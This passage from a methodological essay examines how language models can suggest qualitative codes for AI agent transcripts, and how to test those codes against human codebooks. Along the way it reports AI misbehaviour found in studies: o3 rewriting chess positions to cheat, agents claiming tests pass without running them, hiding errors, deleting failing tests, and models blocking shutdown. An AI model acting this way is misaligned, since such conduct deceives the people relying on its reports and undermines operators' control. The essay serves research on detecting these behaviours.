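On the web-browsing transcripts, one complete run of AutoTraceGT stopped after four batches, when it had processed 120 of the 2,000 transcripts. The six MAST experts read more transcripts than that by hand.

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of transcripts, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 1% of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of 120 contains no example is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance is 0.999¹²⁰, or about 89%. These figures assume independent draws, but drawing 120 from a fixed pool of 2,000 without replacement lowers them by only about one percentage point. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a researcher would need 299 transcripts for the 1% behaviour and 2,995 for the 0.1% behaviour.

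The stopping rule does not prevent the tool from missing rare behaviours. Common behaviours fill the first few rounds and the manager merges their repetitions, so the share of additions falls whether or not something rare remains in the unread transcripts. Even if the sample includes a rare example, the open coder has to notice it and the manager has to keep it separate.

Reading more transcripts is fairly inexpensive. Open coding with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost about half a cent per web-browsing transcript, so coding all 2,000 would cost roughly $11, plus the cost of the later stages. A researcher who cares about rare failures could turn off the stopping rule. A cheaper approach, close to LLooM's second round, is to apply the finished codebook to every transcript and read those that match none of its codes. This would miss a transcript in which an agent does something rare alongside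 several ordinary things.

The Gemini project avoided the sampling problem because its coding model read all 100,000 transcripts. A behaviour in 0.1% of them would appear in about 100 transcripts, enough to form a cluster if the coding model listed it and the embeddings placed those instances close together. For a collection of that size, the weak points are the prompt and the clustering.

*Insights Generator* (2026) uses a second agent to test each proposed pattern against all or much of the collection. The agent reports whether it could confirm the pattern, how common the pattern is, and at least eight pieces of evidence with exact quotes. This test can expose a code that fits only the few transcripts it came from. It can't find behaviours that were never proposed, and its standards don't suit rare behaviours well. The agent must give low confidence to findings from fewer than 20 transcripts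 and must not generalise from a comparison that small. That rule makes sense for claims about how often something happens, but a behaviour in 0.1% of 2,000 transcripts would appear in about two, too few to supply eight pieces of evidence if each must come from a different transcript.

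## What it would mean for a code to lack meaning

A suggested code can look sensible even if an analyst can learn nothing true or useful about the subject model from it. This can happen in at least five ways, and a check that exposes one fault may miss the others. The table gives invented codes for a set of transcripts from a programming agent.

| Suggested code | What the transcripts show | Fault |
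|---|---|---|
| asks before deleting files | The agent deletes files and never asks. | The code is spurious. |
| works with files | Every run involves files. | The code is true but too general to inform. |
| error handling | Some runs retry a failed command, some hide the error from the user, and some delete the failing test. | A tidy name covers a mixed cluster. |
| sycophantic response | The agent agrees with users who are right. The coding prompt gave this label as a sample. | The category comes from the prompt. |
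| aware of being tested | The agent writes "this looks like an evaluation" and carries on as usual. | The word claims more than the text shows. |

### Spurious codes

A spurious code names a pattern that isn't in the text. The quickest check is to require a quote with every code and search the transcripts for it. Qualitative researcher Tanisha Jowsey and others checked quotes this way after asking Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for a thematic analysis of interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Of the eight quotes Copilot returned, it had altered one and made up the other seven. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotes, and all of them came from the interviews, although the model had left words out of four. An exact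 text search would miss one of those four because the model had cut 14 words from the middle of a sentence, so a person has to look at the passage before calling such a quote a fabrication.

A genuine quote can also be filed under a code that it doesn't support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of models playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is good evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The model did make those moves, but they may just have been bad ones.

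Researchers can test whether a code is meaningful by first writing down a mundane explanation for the text, then finding out how often that explanation would produce the same text. For example, suppose the code "tries to confuse the opponent" is applied to a model's odd moves in a game. If the model makes equally odd moves when it is winning easily, the code is probably spurious.

### Codes that are too general

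In *Towards good practice in thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke argue that a theme is probably just a topic summary if researchers could have come up with it before analysing the data. Their example is "good experiences of healthcare", which only names what the interviewees talked about, whereas "validation of my personhood" identifies what made the experiences good. For model outputs, "response to corrections" is a topic, while "accepts a correction and repeats the mistake" shows a developer what the model does. AutoTraceGT's open coder must apply much the same test to its codes.

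The test is too strict for some purposes. A safety researcher could write the code "refuses a harmless request" before reading any transcripts, and would still want to know if a new model did this twice as often as the old one. Comparing how often a code applies in different groups of transcripts, as StringSight does, therefore helps. Researchers can usually drop a code that fits 97% of successful runs and 96% of failed ones.

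Codes can also be uninformative because they stay too close to the text. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a comparison from human-robot interaction research, found that a language model's codes systematically tended to paraphrase. A paraphrase of the false report in the earlier example would be "says that the tests pass". That is accurate but omits the crucial fact that the assistant ran no tests. An analyst can catch this by asking whether the code adds anything to the quote beside it.

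### Mixed clusters

"Error handling" in the table sounds like one behaviour but covers three, and only the retries are harmless. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, which explains Braun and Clarke's approach, recommends looking for a *central organising concept*, a single idea that captures the point of the theme. If the analyst can't state one, the theme may lack coherence. The only idea that unites the three behaviours under "error handling" is that the agent does something after an error.

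A language model can write a plausible central idea for almost any group of texts, so a person should also check whether the cluster has one. They could read a random sample of the cluster and count how many texts fit the definition. They could also hide the name, mix in a few passages from other clusters, and ask a reader to pick them out. If the reader can't, the texts in the cluster probably have nothing in common except the name.

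Some tools are more likely than others to produce codes that lack meaning. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) compared themes from an automated workflow with themes made by people.

| | People | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | 19 | 10 |
| Median codes per theme | 18 | 29 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |

The workflow's largest theme held nearly a third of its codes, compared with about a seventh for the largest human theme. A likely reason is that the workflow compared each new code with existing themes, so the early themes kept absorbing later codes, though the researchers did not test this explanation. AutoTraceGT's preference for merging could have a similar effect. A large theme doesn't necessarily mix unrelated codes, but it is a sensible place to start reading.

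### Categories supplied by the coding model

A coding model can repeat sample features from its prompt, like those in the Gemini project, as findings. It may also use categories from its training. Researchers quoted in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) worried that models might generate themes from earlier data instead of the data they were given. This is a particular risk with transcripts of AI systems, because coding models' training data presumably includes a great deal about sycophancy, hallucination and deception in AI.

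*Position* (2025), a paper on coding clinical transcripts, proposes rerunning parts of the analysis with different random seeds or resampled data and measuring how closely the code assignments agree. This exposes categories that appear by chance, but not a coding model's consistent biases. A model that labels too many outputs sycophantic will do so on every run, and a second model trained on similar text may share the bias.

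Changing what might have supplied the category is more revealing. An analyst can delete "sycophantic response" from the prompt and see whether a similar category still appears. The analyst can also run the same prompt on control texts without the behaviour, such as replies that a person has checked and found free of flattery. If the category appears about as often in the control texts as in the original ones, it came from the coding model or its instructions.

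The prompt can also set the number of categories. De Paoli prompted the model for 14 sub-themes from the parenting interviews, close to the number in the published study. That is a reasonable way to make the two analyses comparable, but the number of sub-themes is then not a finding about the interviews.

### Words that claim more than the text shows

The code "aware of being tested" in the table rests on a single remark. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, criticise a similar step in published research. Researchers asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations, found that the models did better than chance, and called this ability "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues reply that recognising a test in somebody else's transcript is different from knowing that one is being tested. An image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones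 without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

Calling a model "aware" can mean several things that need different evidence. A quote is enough to support the claim that the model mentions it may be in an evaluation. Showing that the model behaves differently when there are signs of an evaluation requires an experiment in which researchers add and remove those signs. If "aware" also means that the model experiences something, neither the quote nor the experiment would establish that.

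Control conditions matter for the same reason. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer could provide dangerous information, and it did. The researchers called this sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, but the result is equally consistent with the model following instructions, which would not be concerning.

"The model is depressed" was one of the sample features in the Gemini project, and a coding model could plausibly apply it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models described their training as punishment and expressed fear of being replaced. The researchers also varied the therapist's manner and gave the models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale designed for people.

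| Therapist's manner | Sessions with a moderate or severe anxiety score |
|---|---|
| Warm | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 96% |
| Neutral | 0% |
| Sets boundaries | 0% |

The scores also depended on how the questions were asked. One mode of ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 when given the questions one at a time and 0 when given them all in a single prompt. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

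An analyst who read only the warm sessions might reasonably choose the code "anxious". The full set of sessions supports a narrower code, such as "reports anxiety to a warm or cognitive therapist". Khadangi and colleagues accept this limit, describing a "conditional behavioural pattern" and making no claim about consciousness or suffering. However, they claim in their subtitle to reveal "internal conflict", and they call the broader phenomenon "synthetic psychopathology".

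Standard technical terms can mislead in the same way. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), "hallucination" could suggest that a model perceived reality and then stopped perceiving it correctly, when it only produced an inaccurate output.

Researchers can test a loaded term by replacing it with the plainest description that fits the same passages, then asking whether the loaded term helps predict anything more. Sometimes it does. "Tries to make the tests pass by any means" attributes a goal to an agent, but it may lead a developer to expect tricks that a list of past actions would not suggest, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program code. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to use such language for how a system functions, but they object that many studies use it without supporting evidence.

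### The objection from reflexive thematic analysis

All of these checks assume that a code can be right or wrong about a text. Braun and Clarke reject this assumption for their own method, which they now call *reflexive thematic analysis*. They treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource, not a bias to remove, and describe themes as "generated, created or constructed". In their view, coding can never be accurate, because it is interpretation and the data have no fixed meaning. They call research of this kind "Big Q", in contrast to "small q" research, which uses qualitative techniques but aims for objectivity and reliability, often with a fixed codebook and a kappa score.

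One of their examples of good practice is a study of transgender adults in New Zealand who had to pass an assessment before receiving gender-affirming healthcare. The researchers reported only two themes. One, "proving gender", presents the assessment as a test of whether people were truly trans. A tool could easily have grouped the same interviews under "experiences of assessment". "Proving gender" is an interpretation of what the assessment does to people, made by researchers who can explain their own position and why they read the interviews that way.

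If a theme is by definition what a situated person makes of the data, software can't produce one, however good the model is. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) take this position in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries. They argue that reflexive methods require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so using generative AI in them is "not methodologically congruent". They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, and those objections could not be answered by checking the quality of codes. The letter excludes generative AI from every phase, including initial coding, so it would rule out having software suggest codes even if a person reviewed every one.

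The argument about method is valid if one accepts the definition, and test results can't refute it. It implies that suggested codes aren't reflexive themes, but not that they are false or useless. Most research on model outputs would count as small q. Cemri and colleagues, for example, measured agreement on the MAST categories and then counted failures, and they didn't claim to offer a personal reading of the transcripts. The letter also describes generative AI as "incapable of meaning making", which is a claim about what models can do and needs its own evidence.

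### Replies to the letter

De Paoli wants researchers to test whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's, rather than ask whether machines can interpret. Alan Turing made a similar move in 1950, when he replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's.

The parenting interviews used as a test covered 12 parents and 21 practitioners, and the original researchers had reported themes for both groups. Jowsey and others had given Copilot all the interviews and asked for every phase of the analysis in one prompt. They got eight themes, all about parents. De Paoli coded each interview separately, merged duplicate codes and then asked for themes, which produced eight for parents and six for practitioners. Many of these themes roughly matched the published ones.

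This shows that one bad result with Copilot isn't conclusive, but the better procedure may not explain the difference, because De Paoli also used a different model more than a year later. De Paoli matched the themes personally, mostly from their labels, and does not think the system did better than the original researchers. By Braun and Clarke's test, several of the new themes are also topic summaries. One sub-theme is "Barriers to Effective Parenting", and Braun and Clarke give "Barriers to…" as a typical sign of a topic summary. The original study had sub-themes such as "Coping strategy: Façade", which at least gives some idea of how parents coped.

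Other replies agree with more of the letter. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, call for critical and ethical engagement with the technology, and argue that rejecting it entirely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify a complete ban. Greenhalgh distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led work that uses AI, and asks who has authority over the interpretation.

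*From bullshit to friction* concedes that language models can't do genuine reflexive analysis and looks for ways to use them in dialogue with a researcher. It also says that models produce unfaithful explanations of themselves. If that is right, the notes in which AutoTraceGT's coding model explains its choice of code are not a record of reflection, though they may still help a person decide whether to keep the code.

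In *Scaling hermeneutics*, Dunivin (2025) leaves interpretation to people and brings in the model after they have written the codebook. A research team read newspaper passages about the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois, argued over them and defined nine codes. They then reworded the definitions for GPT-4, which reached a kappa above 0.6 on eight of the nine codes. Average kappa was 0.68 when the model had to give a reason for each decision and 0.59 when it didn't. Dunivin admits that researchers are less close to the data when they stop coding by hand, and that a model doesn't argue about hard cases as a second coder would.

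This division of labour answers much of the objection, but it does not help with discovery because, as with MAST, people have to notice every behaviour first. With code suggestion, the tool proposes codes first and a person then reviews them. Whether the reviewer still has authority over the interpretation depends on how strongly the first suggestion anchors them, which experiments could test.

### When the text comes from a model

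The reflexive objection concerns research on people. The analyst is trying to understand an interviewee's experiences, and a shallow reading can wrong that person. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* raises this worry about groups already at risk of misrepresentation. A language model may have no lived experience for an analyst to understand. If so, a code for its output may only need to describe a behavior and predict when it will recur.

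This reply is quite convincing, partly because researchers can test codes on models in ways they can't with interviewees. Khadangi and colleagues erased the conversation history between questions to see whether the talk of shame and punishment depended on what the models had said earlier. It hardly changed, with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). A researcher who suspects that a code is wrong can also change one sentence of the prompt and collect a thousand new transcripts. Some researchers ask their interviewees whether a code is fair, but there is little point in asking a model, because its answer may depend on how the question is worded.

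The reply doesn't cover everything in a transcript, because chat logs also contain the words of users, some of whom are lonely, ill or frightened. A code such as "user seeks reassurance" is about a person, so the objection fully applies to it.

Describing even the model's own words takes some interpretation. A program can count question marks, but to judge whether a reply flatters the user, the analyst has to know how much praise the user's work deserved and how people normally talk about such work. This is still less demanding than understanding another person's life.

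A code can be predictive without being worth having. The Portuguese replies in the Gemini project were highly predictable, but nobody needed a code for them. Suppose an agent submits a change without testing it and says so. A developer might code this as "skips verification", a safety researcher as "admits the omission" and a manager as "finishes within budget". All three codes are true and could predict future runs, but which one is worth having depends on what the analyst wants to know.

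An example from Summerfield and colleagues clarifies the role of purpose. In some studies, models instructed both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown sometimes blocked the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better and wavers between the two. They consider the cases formally equivalent and suspect that the menacing story makes the first one look like scheming. They may be right that the same confusion produces both results, but an operator who needs to switch an agent off still has good reason to give the blocked shutdown its own code. That reason comes from the operator's needs and can't be found in the transcripts alone.

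The Gemini researchers left part of this choice to the language model that rated their clusters. Its ratings depended on the wording of the request and on what the model had learned about safety research. People still chose whose interests the ratings should serve, and someone has to read a fair number of the low-rated clusters to tell whether the ratings serve those interests.

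## Comparisons of automatic codes with human codebooks

### The word-intrusion test

Researchers had to judge machine-made categories long before language models could write them. In the 2000s, these categories were often the keyword lists produced by topic models. Researchers usually compared the models by *held-out likelihood*, which measures how well a model predicts the words of documents it has not seen. They also printed a few sensible topics as evidence that the lists were meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics.

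In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people easily pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, so guessing gives about 0.17. In a second test, people see a document's title and opening lines alongside four topics, and choose the topic that doesn't belong.

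Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and had eight online workers do each task. One kind of model generally predicted unseen documents best, but people found its topics the hardest to interpret. Overall, models with better likelihood tended to score lower on word intrusion, a task in which workers try to spot a word that has been added to a topic's own words. For a newspaper topic consisting of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the added word, although it belonged to the topic.

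A good statistical fit is therefore poor evidence that a category is meaningful. The check for mixed clusters, in which a reader looks for passages from elsewhere, is the word intrusion test with passages instead of words. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have used word intrusion often but rarely on specialised collections, partly because human annotation is expensive. Some recent versions have a language model look for the intruder, which is cheaper but only shows that a category is coherent to a model. The paper adds a test called topic word mixing, in which people judge whether a set of words mixes different topics. If they can't tell, the topics are probably too similar. This test could be useful for codebooks with near-duplicate codes.

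Intrusion tests only measure coherence. A code such as "works with files" would pass easily, and a codebook could pass while omitting the most important behaviour in the transcripts. To find omissions, researchers need to compare the codebook with a reference, usually a codebook made by people.

### AutoTraceGT and human lists of failures

Lu and colleagues compared codebooks from AutoTraceGT, their program for automated grounded theory, with experts' lists of failure types on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions for general assistants, many of which require web research) and WebShop (a simulated shopping site). In an earlier project, the experts had read failed runs on each benchmark, listed the types of failure they found and written an explanation for each run. AutoTraceGT coded the same transcripts using GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5 was the LLM judge.

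The comparison uses three measures. *Recall* is the share of the experts' failure types that some category in the automatic codebook matches. *Precision* is the share of automatic categories that match one of the experts' types. *Match* is the share of transcripts for which some category covers the expert's written explanation. The table also gives results for a one-pass baseline, in which GPT-5-mini generated a codebook directly from as many transcripts as fit in its context window.

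| Measure | Method | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | AutoTraceGT | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Recall | One pass | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Precision | AutoTraceGT | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Precision | One pass | 70.0% | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| Match | AutoTraceGT | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Match | One pass | 60.8% | 46.0% | 78.8% |
| Number of categories | AutoTraceGT | 20 | 17 | 13 |
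| Number of categories | One pass | 10 | 12 | 10 |

AutoTraceGT had higher recall and match than the baseline on all three benchmarks, so repeated rounds of coding seem to help. Some of the advantage may come from having more categories. On ALFWorld, it produced twice as many categories as the baseline, and a smaller share of them matched the experts' list. Comparing codebooks of equal length would show how much the procedure contributes.

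The percentages are best read as approximate. The experts' list for GAIA has 11 failure types, and no whole number out of 11 equals 73.7%. Lu and colleagues also report about 500 transcripts per benchmark in one place and 100, 50 and 50 in another. Most of the gaps between the two methods are large enough that small corrections would not reverse them.

Even if the results are taken at face value, the codebooks lacked between a tenth and a quarter of the failure types that people had already found. For 42% of the failed runs on GAIA, no category covered the expert's explanation. Recall weights every failure type equally, so it doesn't show whether the missing types were rare or dangerous.

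### Categories that the experts did not have

For discovery, the automatic categories without a human match are more interesting than those with one. They lower precision, but they may describe behaviour that the experts missed. Lu and colleagues give an example from each benchmark:

- On ALFWorld, "noncompliant inaction" means that the agent chooses no action when it has to choose one. The experts had types for invalid and impossible actions, both of which assume that the agent tried something.
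- On GAIA, "signaled-but-unrealized shifts" means that the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before.
- On WebShop, "mode oscillation without synthesis" means that the agent switches rapidly between paging through results and starting again, without using what it has seen. The experts' list would put this under "inefficient plan", along with quite different problems.

The GAIA example would be useful to a developer, because someone who reads only the agent's stated plans would think it had changed its approach. The WebShop example mostly refines the experts' code, since they had noticed the behaviour and given it a broader name.

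Two graduate students with backgrounds in AI independently reviewed all 17 unmatched categories from the three codebooks. They labelled each one a valid failure, a valid behaviour that isn't a failure, or spurious. Both judged all 17 valid, and they agreed that 14 described failures. This is encouraging, because a tool that often produced spurious categories would probably have produced at least one that the students could reject.

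However, the students read the coding model's own memos alongside the transcript excerpts, so they saw its argument for each category before deciding. All 17 categories came from the tool, with no deliberately false ones added to test whether the students would notice. The sample is also small, since even if one category in ten were spurious, all 17 would be valid about 17% of the time. A category that is valid in this sense can also be too general to use.

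### The LLM judge

The recall and precision figures depend on which descriptions GPT-5 judged to match. Under its fairly strict prompt, GPT-5 could match two descriptions only if they named the same specific move by the agent, and it had to consider whether a fix for one failure would also fix the other. It also had to reject a match if one description was a broad category that merely included the other among unrelated cases.

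Lu and colleagues checked these decisions on 100 pairs of descriptions, half of which GPT-5 had called matches. The same two students labelled the pairs without seeing GPT-5's answers. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with GPT-5. On the 87 pairs where the students agreed, they labelled seven of GPT-5's non-matches as matches and one of its matches as a non-match. If anything, GPT-5 was slightly too strict, so the true recall may be higher than the table shows.

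This check deals with errors in matching but not with behaviours missing from both codebooks, because the judge only receives existing descriptions. If the experts and GPT-5-mini both overlook that an agent deletes its logs, recall and precision stay the same. The judge and the coding model also come from the same company and may well share assumptions about what counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out biases shared by advanced models, and recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

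### Stability between runs

To test how consistent AutoTraceGT's codebooks are between runs, Lu and colleagues ran the program three times for each combination of three data sets and four coding models, using different transcripts each time. They averaged the embeddings of all the categories in each codebook and measured the similarity of two codebooks as the cosine similarity of their averages, which is 1 when the averages point in the same direction.

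The median similarity was 0.929 between repeat runs and 0.791 between codebooks from different combinations of data and model. Codebooks about customer service and software repair can have a similarity near 0.79 because both describe agents, actions and mistakes in similar language. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at roughly 0.79. Rescaling the result the way kappa corrects for chance gives (0.929 − 0.791) / (1 − 0.791), or about 0.66. This places repeat runs about two-thirds of the way from the typical unrelated pair to identical averages.

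Even "unrelated" is a little too strong, because 162 of the 594 pairs behind the 0.791 share a data set by the design of the experiment and differ only in the coding model. A separate test on ALFWorld gave 0.777 for comparisons with codebooks from other data sets, so the baseline is high either way. The difference between repeat runs and other pairs is still far too large to be chance, and since each run used new transcripts, AutoTraceGT must be detecting something consistent in the data.

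The measure is poor at showing whether a particular category is present. In a codebook of 20 categories, each contributes a twentieth of the average, so adding or removing one barely changes the result. For example, the codebook from the run without the preference for merging had six extra categories, but its similarity to the original was 0.957, higher than the average for repeat runs. Two codebooks could score above 0.95 even if only one included the rare behaviour a safety researcher was looking for.

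Stability also doesn't show whether codes reflect a pattern in the transcripts or a tendency of the coding model. Codebooks made by different models from the same data resembled each other more than codebooks from different data sets did, which is evidence that the data affect the codes, but all four models came from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the software transcripts. Those runs met the stopping rule and ended with a median of 11 categories, but one outside model on one data set is a limited check.

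The same question applies to the theories that AutoTraceGT produced for the three failure benchmarks. Each theory attributes failure to an agent that keeps acting without using feedback. Lu and colleagues see this as agreement with the experts' earlier account, in which early errors cascade through a run. They may be right, but the same agreement would appear if the coding model tended to explain any failed run this way.

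### Predicting failure

Researchers can also test a codebook by how well it predicts outcomes. Lu and colleagues built codebooks from one set of transcripts and applied them to the first half of each transcript in another set. A classifier then used the codes to predict whether each run would fail. They scored the predictions by ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

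They compared the AutoTraceGT codebook with a simpler *few-shot codebook*, which a language model made by listing concrete behaviours from some example transcripts. They also tried both codebooks together, direct prediction by a language model, and clustering the transcripts' embeddings into ten groups. The table gives the results with GPT-5-mini. Tau-Bench tests customer-service agents, Go-Browse tests web browsing, and SWE-agent repairs software.

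| Basis for the prediction | Tau-Bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.702 |
| Few-shot codebook | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| AutoTraceGT codebook | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Both codebooks | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.772 |
| Ten embedding clusters | 0.687 | 0.620 | 0.767 |

On Tau-Bench, the few-shot codebook alone did better than AutoTraceGT's alone with all four coding models. On Go-Browse, the two were about equal with GPT-5-mini, and on SWE-agent, AutoTraceGT's was better. Combining them worked best on each data set, so the two codebooks seem to contain partly different information. This may be because AutoTraceGT's prompt encourages abstract codes, while the few-shot prompt specifies concrete ones.

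The clusters in the bottom row did better than either codebook on Tau-Bench and almost as well as AutoTraceGT on SWE-agent, but a developer learns nothing from a run's cluster number. As with topic models, clusters can predict well without being meaningful. A useful code, such as one for falsely reporting a second check, may also be unrelated to the benchmark score.

Readable codes do let people act on a prediction. In a regression on the Go-Browse runs, clicking a visible button or link was associated with success (coefficient −2.59), while clicking and then finishing without verification was associated with failure (+3.28). A developer could respond by adding a verification step. This regression is weaker evidence than the prediction test, because the coding model formed its categories under instructions that let it see which runs had failed.

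### Scoring open codes without a correct answer

All comparisons with a human codebook treat the human list as the correct answer, although the purpose of inductive coding is to find things that aren't on a list. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* by comparing each coder, human or machine, with the whole group.

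Their program first merges the codes of all coders into one combined list. It joins codes with nearly identical labels, has a language model write a definition for each code, and then repeatedly merges codes whose labels and definitions have similar embeddings. A code counts for more in the combined list if more coders found it. The program also adjusts for coders who produce very many codes. It then calculates four measures for each coder:

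- *Coverage* is how much of the weighted combined list the coder found.
- *Overlap* is the same calculation after removing the coder's own contribution, so it measures agreement with the others.
- *Novelty* measures how much the coder contributed that nobody else found.
- *Divergence* is how far the distribution of the coder's codes differs from that of the other coders.

An invented example with three coders shows how the first three work. It leaves out the adjustment for the number of codes.

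| Combined code | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports a test it did not run | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| retries a failed command | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| deletes a log file | no | no | yes | 1 |

Coder C found codes with a total weight of 4 out of 6, so C's coverage is 0.67. Without C's own votes, the weights are 2, 2 and 0, and C found 2 out of 4, which gives an overlap of 0.5. Coder A has a coverage of 0.83 and an overlap of 0.75. A scores higher on both measures, but only C noticed the deleted log file, which counts towards C's novelty.

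Chen and colleagues tested the measures on 127 chat messages between the designers of Physics Lab, an online learning program, and teachers who used it. Four people and four machine coders coded the messages to study how the online community had formed. The researchers then replaced one machine coder with deliberately bad versions. One was told to produce far too many codes, one was given an irrelevant conversation, and one combined both flaws.

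| Machine coder | Overlap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.6% | 64.9% |
| Too many codes | 57.9% | 67.3% |
| Irrelevant conversation | 15.6% | 75.7% |
| Irrelevant conversation and too many codes | 25.2% | 76.3% |

The coders that read the wrong conversation stand out for their low overlap and high divergence. The last of these produced 1,775 codes, compared with 514 for the normal coder, but still agreed less with the group. Producing more codes raised overlap in both cases, so high overlap can partly reflect a long list of codes. Divergence hardly changed with the number of codes, which makes it the better warning sign here. The results were stable when Chen and colleagues repeated the merging, with a coefficient of variation below 0.1 for every measure.

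An error involving a whole conversation is much larger than most analysts will encounter. Five spurious codes in an otherwise good list of 500 would hardly change any of these figures. A coder who had read nothing relevant also had an overlap of nearly 16%, presumably because codes such as "asks a question" fit almost any chat.

A more serious problem is that the measures cannot distinguish a coder who notices a real behaviour that everyone else missed from one who invents a behaviour. Both gain novelty and move away from the group. An analyst can use the figures to choose whose codes to inspect, but has to check the transcripts to find out whether the behaviour is real. The weighting also assumes that agreement between coders is informative, but the four machine coders in the test were one language model with four prompts, so a bias of that model could count as agreement among four coders.

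Other researchers may define measures with these names differently. *From Quotes to Concepts* (Parfenova, Graus and Pfeffer, 2026) uses "coverage" for the share of passages that a method puts into any category, and "novelty" for the share of categories with only one member. The paper grouped codes from Dutch parliamentary debates either with clustering algorithms or by having language models form the groups directly. The language models' categories resembled human topic labels more closely than the clusters did, but they covered only about 20% of the passages. One clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, left between 88% and 90% of a test set ungrouped. Good agreement with human labels is less impressive when a method leaves out most of the material.

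### Codes found only by people or only by machines

In *Processes Matter*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues used the Physics Lab chats to examine what kind of behaviour each coder tends to notice, which scores do not show. They first compared five automatic methods based on topic modelling and GPT-4o. Methods that coded long stretches of conversation gave broad labels such as "future plans", while those that coded each message gave more specific labels, such as "manage user expectations", which were closer to what people had written.

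The researchers then merged the human codes with those of the two message-by-message methods and examined a sample of 81 merged codes. Of these, 57 came only from people or only from machines. Two researchers judged how much each of the 57 would add to the study and divided the 20 most valuable into codes about what a message said and codes about its role in the conversation.

| Found only by | Codes | Substantial gain | About content | About the conversation |
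|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Machine coders | 40 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The machine coders contributed more of the valuable codes than the human coders did, but also many more codes with little or no value. One useful machine code was "consult on educational standards", for a message in which a designer asked teachers which circuit symbol current textbooks use. One of the human codes was "topic change without response", for a message in which a teacher asked about mechanics experiments straight after an explanation of circuit diagrams, without reacting to the explanation. A coder can notice this behaviour only by comparing the message with the one before it.

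Twenty codes from one chat is a small sample, the same research team made the judgements of value, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the pattern makes sense for a method that codes one message at a time, and similar behaviour is common in agent transcripts. For instance, an assistant may accept a correction and repeat the mistake ten steps later. Each message looks normal on its own, so the problem is visible only in the sequence. AutoTraceGT codes longer stretches, which should make such sequences easier to find, but the comparison with experts' lists did not test this separately.

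Chen and colleagues recommend that people and models code in parallel and then combine their results. This would preserve both the six human codes about the conversation and the 11 machine codes about content. However, it saves less time, because people must do some coding before they look at the model's suggestions.

### Agreement on survey answers

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5.4 on 903 answers from a survey of doctoral students in Europe. The survey's six open questions covered topics such as finances and well-being. Five people and the model independently created codes for the answers and grouped the codes into themes.

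Kappa requires a shared list of codes, but each coder had a different list. The researchers therefore used the *adjusted Rand index*, which depends on how each coder grouped the answers and not on the names of the codes. It counts the pairs of answers that both coders put together or both separated, then corrects for chance so that 0 is the value expected from random grouping and 1 is perfect agreement.

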